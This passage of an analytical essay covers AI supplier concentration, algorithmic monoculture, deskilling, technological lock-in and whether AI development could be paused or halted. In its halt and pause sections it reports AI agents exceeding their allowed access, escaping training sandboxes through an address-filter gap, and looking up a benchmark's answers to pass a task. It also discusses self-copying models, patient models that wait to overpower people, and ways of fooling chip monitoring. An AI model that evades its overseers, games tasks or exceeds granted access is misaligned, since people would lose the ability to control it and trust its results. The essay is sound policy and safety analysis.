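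A developer that uses its current model to judge the next one can measure this problem by having people mark a sample of the answers, as Kim and colleagues recommend, and then calculating the judge's error separately for each model.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analysed two firms that hire in turn from the same applicants. If both use the same ranking, the second firm hires the next applicant on the list, and any errors in the ranking affect both firms. The second firm may instead spot a good applicant whom the first overlooked if each firm forms its own view. They proved that sharing an algorithm can leave the firms with worse employees overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own judgement.

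Screening job applicants with language models can also leave more of them without an interview at any firm. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms picked applicants at random, only about 0.3% (0.75 to the power of 20) would get no interview. When each firm picked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

The random figure is too strict a standard, because every firm should reject an applicant who is unsuitable for the job. The 20% therefore includes sensible rejections as well as shared mistakes. Peng and Garg, whose theory the simulation was partly meant to test, also argue that monoculture helps applicants on average, because when firms agree on whom they want, those people get several offers and can choose the best. But someone the model has misjudged doesn't benefit, and can't discover the mistake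 by applying elsewhere.

### Changing suppliers

SpaceX, which also owns the AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, on 14 August 2026. On 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to keep to OpenAI's terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided for, and Cursor would get no new models in the meantime.

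Cursor was well placed to cope with losing OpenAI's models. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Cursor's chief executive put them at about 5% of user traffic. Users could also have bought access from OpenAI themselves or through a cloud provider such as Microsoft. A co-founder of Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, immediately promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

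Nobody ended up having to switch. OpenAI extended the access on 12 November without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and announced a new agreement on 2 December, by which time Cursor had become Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement covers OpenAI's newest models and adds protections governing how SpaceX may use them and their outputs. A customer that could have managed without OpenAI would have had less to fear from the deadline, so the case is better evidence of how dependence affects bargaining than of how hard it is to migrate.

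The US Department of Defense had much more to move. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on "all lawful uses". On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the court record, describes a formal order on 6 March that required their removal as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September.

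The department missed that date. On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (Mondaq, 2026) gives the deadline as 30 September, so the department may have given itself more time. On 5 October, 213 days after the order, it announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

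Accounts of the transition conflict. Michael said that work on Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, had moved months earlier. But in a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, several people said that Claude was part of Maven and that the department still used it widely in the last week of September, including in operations against Iran. A former defence official told the BBC that such systems are "not just plug and play". Michael had a reason to play down the difficulty of the move, and some of the BBC's sources, who included contractors, may have had reasons to exaggerate it.

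Michael conceded that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, since any supplier might fall behind. The department has since signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Michael also said that users liked the replacements better, but nobody has published a comparison of how well the work went before, during and after the change.

Anthropic's lawsuits have not settled the matter. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a court in California ruled for the company in August, while one in Washington ruled for the government on 25 September, by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Even if Anthropic wins, the department will have rebuilt its systems around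 other models, and returning to Anthropic's would require another migration.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns of legal risk and disruption for government contractors that rely on Anthropic's models. A contractor may not know it relies on these models if they are built into a tool it bought from another company.

Customers who stay with the same supplier also have to migrate when it retires a model. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that programs still requesting these models after 11 December will get an error, because OpenAI won't redirect the requests. Versions that customers have fine-tuned will stop working the same day. The recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input.

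| Change in 2026 | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI retires GPT-5 and o3 from its API | Six months | Shutdown set for 11 December |
| The Pentagon removes Anthropic's products | 180 days | It took 213 days |
| OpenAI ends Cursor's access | 76 days | OpenAI extended the access and then renewed it |
| Anthropic turns off Claude Fable 5 after a government order | Practically none | The model returned after nineteen days |

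A customer is safe only if it can switch within its notice period, and it won't know how long switching takes until it has tried. None of these changes began with a customer finding a fault. A customer who discovers that a model is giving dangerous advice needs to switch the same day, which a department that takes seven months to move can't do. An open-weight model running on the customer's own machines can be a fallback if somebody has already tested it on the same work.

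### What people forget how to do

The available checker that differs most from an AI model is usually a person, but people can lose the skills they need to check its work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines this risk at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. It compares examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

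Nobody had assigned the doctors to use AI or not, so something else may have caused the fall. Counting the examinations with AI, the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have hurried. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, below the earlier rate without it. AI usually raises detection, so perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the workload affected everyone. Or the doctors may have become less attentive, and the AI made up only part of the loss. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill that each had practised on more than 2,000 patients, but a habit of waiting for the software to point something out could form in that time, and might fade as fast.

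Experiments that randomly assign AI to programmers mostly measure whether people acquire a skill, not whether experts lose one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study done at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with access to an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to supervise AI-written software. The assisted group finished the programming task about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could explain.

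This small study covered one library and an assistant that people had to ask for help, and it did not test what they remembered a month later. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write everything, but they chose how to use it, so keener learners may have asked more questions. Results for beginners were different in *Studying the Effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners in Introductory Programming* (Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues, 2023), a study of 69 young people aged 10 to 17. Those who had an AI code generator completed more of the exercises and did no worse on later tasks without it. This may be because their training made them alternate between writing code with the generator and changing code by hand.

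Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer. In 2013, after an analysis of flight data found more errors in manual handling, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. A hospital could similarly have its doctors do some examinations without AI and track their detection rates. Patients in those examinations would lose whatever benefit the AI brings, so the hospital would have to decide how much of that loss to accept to keep its doctors able to work without AI.

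### Increasing returns and lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how an industry can lose its alternatives without anyone deciding to give them up. His *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) describes two technologies, A and B, and people who choose between them one at a time, in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adoption makes the chosen technology more attractive to the next person, for example because engineers learn to improve it.

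Suppose, with invented numbers, that the natural preference is worth 20 points and each earlier adopter adds 1 point. Someone who prefers A will still choose B once B is more than 20 adopters ahead. From then on everyone chooses B, and its lead can only grow. Arthur showed that one technology eventually wins. Which one wins depends on the chance order of early events, which is called path dependence. The winner may be the worse technology if the loser would have improved faster with the same number of users. Without increasing returns, both technologies survive in his model.

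The transformer design has clearly benefited in this way. Engineers know it well and have spent years tuning software and chips to run it quickly. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware, and that better ideas may fail because they don't. A new design has to compete with a transformer that has had far more work put into it, and small early tests will make the new design look worse than it might become.

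But the adopters in Arthur's model each make one choice and ignore its effect on later adopters. A large AI company can look further ahead and afford to fund a rival design at a loss for years. Developers can also adopt new designs gradually. AI21's Jamba, released in 2024, combined transformer layers with another kind, called Mamba layers, and ran on ordinary AI chips.

Spending on data centres only partly fits the theory. Once a company has paid for a data centre, that sunk cost gives it a reason to keep using the building, but gives nobody else a reason to choose the same technology. Increasing returns come from what the spending makes cheaper or better for others, such as chips and software. Most of today's AI chips are good at multiplying large grids of numbers, which many designs other than the transformer also need. The chips also become outdated within years, so their owners regularly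 have to choose again. Data centres therefore tie companies to a broad style of computing, and to their chip suppliers, more tightly than to the transformer.

Economists also dispute how often lock-in does much harm. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argue that if a better alternative were worth the cost of switching, somebody could usually profit by organising the switch. This argument is strong for faults that customers would pay to avoid, but weaker for a fault such as unreadable reasoning, which may harm people who are not customers.

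It's also unclear whether a new architecture would make models' mistakes more varied. Kim and colleagues found similar errors across different base architectures, but most of those were variants of the transformer. If the errors are similar mainly because the models share training data, a completely different design trained on the same text might repeat many of them.

### When standardising is safer

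A single widely used model gets more scrutiny than each of ten obscure ones would. Its developer can also correct it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it rolled back GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of people in about a day. If those people had been using ten companies' models with the same fault, each company would have had to find and fix it.

Neither advantage is reliable. Researchers took about two years to find Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software used by a large share of websites, which was disclosed in 2014. A supplier's system for sending repairs to every customer can also spread faults. In July 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Releasing updates to a small group first avoids much of this danger and keeps most of the benefit of a single standard.

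Keeping alternatives also costs money and sometimes lowers quality. A company with two suppliers has to write and test its instructions twice, check two sets of security arrangements, and perhaps give up a discount. Combining the models' answers may also give worse results than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, though some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. The vote did badly partly because it gave weaker models equal weight. It is better to rely on the best model and have a person check when the models disagree.

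Competition already gives many customers a choice. Cursor offered models from several companies before OpenAI's notice, and the Pentagon found three replacements for Claude within months. Suppliers can still cut customers off for commercial reasons. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, Anthropic restricted access for Windsurf, another coding tool, in June 2025 amid reports that OpenAI might buy it. But such a decision may be only a nuisance to a customer whose software works with several models.

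There are fewer suppliers to choose from further down the supply chain. Tran points out that a government running a model in its own country may still need foreign chips, software tools and updates. Rival developers can also depend on the same infrastructure. Clubic relays a report that Anthropic pays SpaceX, which also owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. A customer that buys Claude and keeps xAI's Grok in reserve should ask whether a single data centre failure would stop both.

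## Whether AI development can still be slowed or stopped

The AI industry's small number of suppliers limits customers' choices, but it also makes the industry easier to control. A government that wanted to stop companies from training more capable models would have to watch only a handful of chip factories and a modest number of large data centres. It could lose this advantage if chips spread more widely, if training comes to need fewer of them, or if somebody builds a dangerous model before the government acts.

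### What a halt would require

*The Closing Window*, a paper Barnett presented at a machine-learning workshop in 2026, examines whether governments could still restrain AI development if they came to believe its risks were unacceptable. Barnett recommends policies that would keep a halt possible without imposing one now.

He assumes that a halt would work roughly like this:

- States prohibit training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power.
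- They move all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that new chips go nowhere else.
- Monitoring devices check that nobody is using the chips for prohibited training.
- States restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on training equally capable models with less computing power.
- Each state lets its rivals verify all of this.

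People could go on using existing models. The rules focus on training because it takes far more chips than running a finished model does.

Barnett thinks slowing AI development would require much the same mechanisms as stopping it, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. A government willing to accept much weaker assurance, for example by relying on companies' legal liability for harm, could do without most of these mechanisms.

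### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett describes 15 changes that could make halting AI development far harder or impossible. He sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | Ways of fooling the monitoring |
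| Limits on training | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer | Training spread over many small sites; failed restrictions on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without people | | |
| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | AI companies' influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

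Barnett considers five developments almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. The most extreme is the release of a dangerous model that can obtain its own computing power and copy itself to new servers. He cites a RAND report that considers countermeasures such as shutting down the internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these might fail, because some data centres have shielding.

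A reversible problem can still cause an irreversible one. Barnett marks eight of the other fourteen developments as possible direct causes of somebody building a catastrophically dangerous model, and he rates two of those eight as reversible. For instance, a state that refuses inspections can change its mind, but if it has already built such a model, letting inspectors in won't undo that.

### The spread of chips

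Large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, so most of it would be easy to find. But a halt could fail if inspectors missed even a small share of the chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous training run takes 100,000 chips and the world has 10 million. Inspectors who tracked 99% of the chips would miss just enough for one run. If the world had 50 million chips, inspectors who tracked 99% would miss enough for five runs, though somebody would still have to bring the missing chips together or train across many sites.

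Smuggled chips leave few formal records. States that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, and most states will be reluctant to show foreign inspectors the chips in their military data centres. Even an honest state would therefore have trouble convincing its rivals that it is hiding nothing.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, and those factories depend on a few suppliers of memory and of the machines that print circuits. Barnett recommends keeping production concentrated, building tamper-resistant location tracking into new chips, and steering small buyers towards renting computing power over the internet.

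He is not quite consistent about how permanent the damage would be. He writes that widespread chips "might be effectively irreversible", but rates losing track of them as only difficult to reverse. The milder rating seems more reasonable. Chips become outdated within years, so governments that controlled new production could wait for the missing ones to lose their value. But waiting works only if old chips don't become enough to train a dangerous model.

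### Training with less computing power

An amount of computing power that is too small to reach a given level of AI ability today might well become sufficient, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level with less. This is known as algorithmic progress. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

If the improvement continues at a steady rate, the time until hidden chips are enough is

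years = log(computing power needed ÷ computing power available in hiding) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

Suppose a dangerous model needs 1,000 times as much computing power as anyone could gather in hiding. A halt based on restricting chips would last 6.3 years if that requirement fell by a factor of three each year, but only 1.7 years if it fell by a factor of 60. Governments could keep lowering the legal limit on computing power, but they would have to inspect smaller and smaller clusters. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough for a dangerous model, they would have to give up enforcing the limit.

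Algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse because nobody can make thousands of engineers forget a published method. States could only try to prevent further progress. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would need some restrictions on research, which inspectors might enforce by tracking and interviewing researchers. Such enforcement is more practical than it sounds because relatively few people can advance the leading models, but it would become much less practical once AI systems could do the research themselves.

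The historical rates may be too high for this purpose. They come from years in which companies spent heavily and tested ideas on thousands of chips. A halt would prohibit many of those tests, so progress would probably slow. The estimates also differ by a factor of 20, so they are a poor basis for predicting when the option will disappear.

### Proving that a model is gone

If a government orders a company to delete every copy of a dangerous model it trained, and the company obeys, rival governments still have no way to know that it did. Inspectors can watch someone erase a disk, but they can't confirm that no other copy exists, since the weights of the largest open models fit on a portable drive.

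Careful records of the training would not rule out a hidden copy of the weights. Barnett points out that somebody might extract the weights from the hardware without leaving a trace in the logs, through a side channel such as tiny variations in a chip's power use. This would be easier for the developer than for any outside spy, because the developer has the machines. A government that distrusts the developer or the developer's government therefore has to assume that a copy may survive.

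Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, preventing large training runs is no longer enough. States would also have to monitor how people use chips, including those in small clusters that could run the model, and keep the developer under surveillance in case a copy gets out, though one may already have gotten out before the surveillance began.

How much this matters depends on what makes the model dangerous. A copy on a drive does nothing until someone runs it, and a few chips can do only a limited amount of work. If the danger is that thousands of copies could carry out AI research together, tracking most of the world's chips would still limit what the owner of a secret copy could do. Tracking would offer little protection if one copy could help someone make a biological weapon.

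### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and he describes no scoring method. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt. Barnett and Scher (2025) set out the position of MIRI's governance team in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They regard loss of control as the default outcome if companies soon build AI that substantially surpasses people, and they propose an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt development on demand. They argue that even people who doubt this danger should want the switch, since it would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability.

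Barnett classes AI companies' political influence as reversible, which seems too optimistic, given how industries have obstructed the control of other technologies once they had a stake in them. Someone with Barnett's views might be expected to make the opposite error and exaggerate how fast the option to slow or stop AI development is disappearing.

A bigger difficulty is Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model. It covers models that could do large-scale harm themselves, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that someone could alter to do either. METR has attributed most of the recent near-doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to AI. If that counts as substantial help, then by his definition somebody has already built a dangerous model, and one of the five nearly irreversible things has happened. Barnett treats today's models as safe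 enough to keep running during a halt, but he gives no measurable line between them and dangerous ones.

He accepts that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. That is sensible for cheap measures, such as recording where chips are. The argument is weaker for expensive measures, because the same uncertainty means governments might still be able to slow or stop AI development decades from now.

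### The argument that the first attempt must succeed

Governments would have little use for a halt if they could correct a dangerous AI system after building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that they could not. Their subject is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended. The argument runs roughly as follows:

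1. Developers will eventually build a system that could overpower them, and everyone else, if it tried.
2. Tests on weaker systems can't show whether it will try, because no weaker system has ever had a real opportunity.
3. If it does try, people will have no later chance to correct it.
4. Alignment therefore has to work the first time it matters, without the trial and error that engineers usually depend on.

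Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but they can't reach it after launch, and experienced teams have lost probes to faults that would have taken minutes to fix on Earth.

The argument by itself shows only that failure would be final. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that failure is also likely, because present training methods give developers very little control over the goals a system ends up with. Someone who thinks those methods work well could accept all four steps of the argument and still not be very worried.

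### A sudden jump or a gradual climb

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objects that the book's argument relies on a sudden jump in AI ability, which the book does little to defend. Defenders of the argument reply that slow progress also reaches a dangerous level of ability eventually, and that some system will still be the first to reach it.

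That reply is correct, but the speed still matters a lot. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, the final harmless one will closely resemble the first dangerous one, and people can learn much more from it than they could if the gap were large. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. General measures of ability have risen fairly steadily, but particular abilities have jumped, such as GPT-6 Astra's skill at solving mathematics problems without written reasoning.

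Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the picture more thoroughly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. In their view, a system gets power mostly when people give it access to something, and organisations do this slowly, over decades. A system will have to perform well on less important decisions before anybody lets it make important ones, so a badly misaligned system should fail where failure does little harm. They also expect ordinary precautions, such as narrow permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, to work even on a system whose goals are wrong.

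The view that people will hand over power to AI step by step describes hospitals and banks much better than AI companies. Anthropic already has tens of thousands of agents working at once inside the company. OpenAI's agents also reached Hugging Face's systems without anyone giving them access, which is a problem for any such view. But OpenAI did shut its agents down, and the attack was a long way from overpowering anybody.

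### What weaker systems can teach

The second step of the argument would be false if lessons from today's systems carried over to stronger ones. At OpenAI, some lessons did carry over between July and October 2026, but not reliably.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI cut most of the connections its models could use to reach the internet during training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It kept some for purposes such as logging. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* describes how an agent still reached the internet on 20 September. The agent had to identify a person from biographical clues, using a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it wrote code to query other search engines, but the queries failed. It guessed that the task came from a known benchmark, downloaded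 the benchmark's questions from the stored copy and searched them for the answer. It also found a gap in the internet address filter and reached a public chatbot.

OpenAI's written safety case for this training had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Two months after one escape, and after a serious effort to learn from it, the company had missed another way out. It then had teams of agents look for more. They found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that offered limited internet access, and OpenAI fixed them. People who expect gradual change can reasonably see this as ordinary engineering, in which each failure exposes faults that people then fix.

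Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that all of these agents were poor at hiding what they did. Engineers learn from the failures they notice, and they may notice fewer in a more capable system. Models now recognise tests more often, which gives this reply some support. A developer that fixes everything its tests reveal may still know little about how the system would behave if it had a real chance of succeeding.

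### Whether there would be a second chance

The third step depends partly on how patient the models are. Suppose four successive models would have a 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% chance of succeeding if they tried to overpower people. If the first model tries at once, it will almost certainly fail, and people will have a warning and a reason to stop. If each model waits for good odds, the first attempt may come from the fourth, with no earlier warning and a 50% chance of success.

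So far, agents have mostly acted without such patience. The agent that reached the chatbot on 20 September was apparently just trying to finish its task. This is mildly reassuring, because the faults of impulsive systems show up early, but it is weak evidence about systems that can plan over months.

There would also be many AI systems rather than one. Developers could use other models to monitor a suspect one, and if only some of them failed, people might still control most of the world's computers. But the monitoring models may share the suspect model's faults, particularly if the same company made them.

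The conclusion holds in a limited form, since a system that could defeat every attempt to correct it would, almost by definition, have to be safe from the start. People disagree about how much they can learn before such a system exists, and they can't settle that by waiting for the first one. Anyone who takes the possibility of such a system seriously has a reason to want a way to stop development before it is built.

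Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. They think attempts to stop the spread of AI would be hard to enforce and would concentrate it in a few organisations, each of which would be a single point of failure. This is a fair objection to making a halt permanent, and perhaps to some of the hardware controls, but it applies less to knowing where the chips are.

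### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped or delayed parts of their own work at least four times in 2026, so at this level stopping is clearly possible.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical level for hacking | Some frontier training | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | The largest run restarted on 28 August, and Astra came out in September |
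| Anthropic, summer | Came after its own models had broken into outside systems | Outside hacking tests, and riskier training environments | Several weeks | A further delay in November |
| OpenAI, September | The escape on 20 September | All training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools | At most 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Due to begin in January |

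OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* identifies both triggers for the August pause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources into safety. Four days after restarting its largest run, OpenAI confirmed that its model Astra had reached the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company released Astra that month with stronger safeguards, so the pause allowed time for precautions but did not prevent the capability's release.

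The September pause was wider and shorter. OpenAI first stopped only the affected training run, then extended the pause to its other leading models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects the decision to a separate set of incidents involving government websites. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says training restarted on 1 October. The 11 days appear to run from the escape, so the pause on the other models must have been shorter. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model that had escaped, even though the reward had correctly penalised its behaviour. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

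OpenAI also held back a finished model. Reuters, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, said in September that the company was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back to meet its safety standards. Shelving a release doesn't stop development. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since acted as a monitor in an AISI simulation.

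Anthropic's November delay is different because no accident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei explaining that Anthropic wanted better security for its weights and better alignment before training its next generation of models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continue, that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to areas such as security and monitoring, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January.

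### How much time a pause buys

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects his model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use whatever its researchers learn in the meantime.

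These claims are compatible, since a company can lose six weeks against its competitors while hardly changing the date when AI becomes dangerous. The estimate comes from a model of future AI progress with many uncertain assumptions, so the exact number of days means little. But the reasoning behind it is sound and applies to any pause that stops training while research continues.

Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates the effects on two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all office work.

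| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, for every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Unlike a one-off pause, a waiting period delays every generation of models, giving people time to find faults in each model before it helps to build its successor.

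### Calls for a slower pace

More than 1,100 AI workers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in the summer, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that the signatories asked Washington to back international work on the technology and institutions for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause. Their request is close to what Barnett recommends. The letter may have attracted so many signatures because people who disagree about whether to slow down can agree on making a slowdown possible.

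Amodei followed in September with an essay that proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of development. The United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the November essay as a sequel to the September one. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Hours later, the heads of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become.

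The US government has refused to slow AI development. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, while leading executives urged caution. His administration has supported some related measures, including a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and a voluntary accord with AI companies. It also has the power to intervene. In June, its order led Anthropic to turn off Claude Fable 5 within hours. Barnett rates most political obstacles of this kind as reversible, since a government can change its policy far more easily than it can find a million missing chips.

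### One company's pause and a halt across countries

Amodei considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that only the first reason would disappear if every country joined a pause, and wishes Amodei would say whether he would then support one. thezvi also finds no real argument in Amodei's essay for the belief that companies can make the risks very small.

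The dispute is largely about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei estimates that the United States rarely leads China by more than 6 to 12 months. If a few extra months are enough, the United States can slow down alone and still be ahead. Lifland thinks it will take many years, in which case no domestic slowdown can be long enough without an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research soon, use the time to negotiate, and resume as slowly as it can if China refuses.

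None of the pauses in 2026 comes close to testing such an agreement. Each company decides for itself when its pause begins, what it covers and when conditions are good enough to resume, while its rivals continue development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions to slow down.

Outsiders can currently verify very little. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its training or will see the new one. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock-market listing. The article says Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in the filing could have legal consequences. OpenAI described its 1 October restart in a post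 about three weeks later.

Watching data centres from outside would not help much to confirm a pause, because a company that stops training can use the same chips to serve its customers. Barnett therefore wants devices that can distinguish training from ordinary use without revealing everything else the chip is doing. Existing versions are mostly prototypes, and they would have to withstand a government determined to cheat. Embedded evaluators could confirm a pause at a single company sooner, if the company shows them enough. thezvi reports that companies have not given evaluators the full access that the promise implied, partly to protect trade secrets.

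Rival states have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. But a finished AI model is easier to hide than a missile because it can be copied onto a portable drive. An agreement on AI would be easiest to verify while dangerous training still needs huge data centres and nobody has a finished model to hide.

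## Weighing a lost option against the cost of waiting

Maintaining the ability to halt AI development takes money and effort now, and governments may never use it. Most caution about irreversible decisions similarly requires effort or expense up front for a benefit that depends on what people learn later. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value the chance to learn more before deciding.

### Quasi-option value

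In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on a natural area. Nobody can undo the construction, but people may later learn how much the untouched land is worth. A planner who compares only the expected benefits and costs will build too readily, because that comparison leaves out the value of being able to act on later knowledge. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value and showed that it exists even for a risk-neutral planner. Claude Henry reached much the same result that year and called it the irreversibility effect.

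Suppose a company can publish a model's weights today and immediately gain 10. Later it gains another 30 if the model proves harmless, which is 80% likely, or loses 100 if the model proves harmful. The numbers are invented and include gains and losses to other people.

| Choice today | What follows | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release irrevocably | The company lives with the result | 10 + 24 − 20 = 14 |
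| Hold back and learn the truth | It releases the model only if harmless | 24 |
| Hold back and learn nothing | It releases the model anyway | 24 − 20 = 4 |
| Release in a form it can recall | It learns the truth and recalls the model if harmful | 10 + 24 = 34 |

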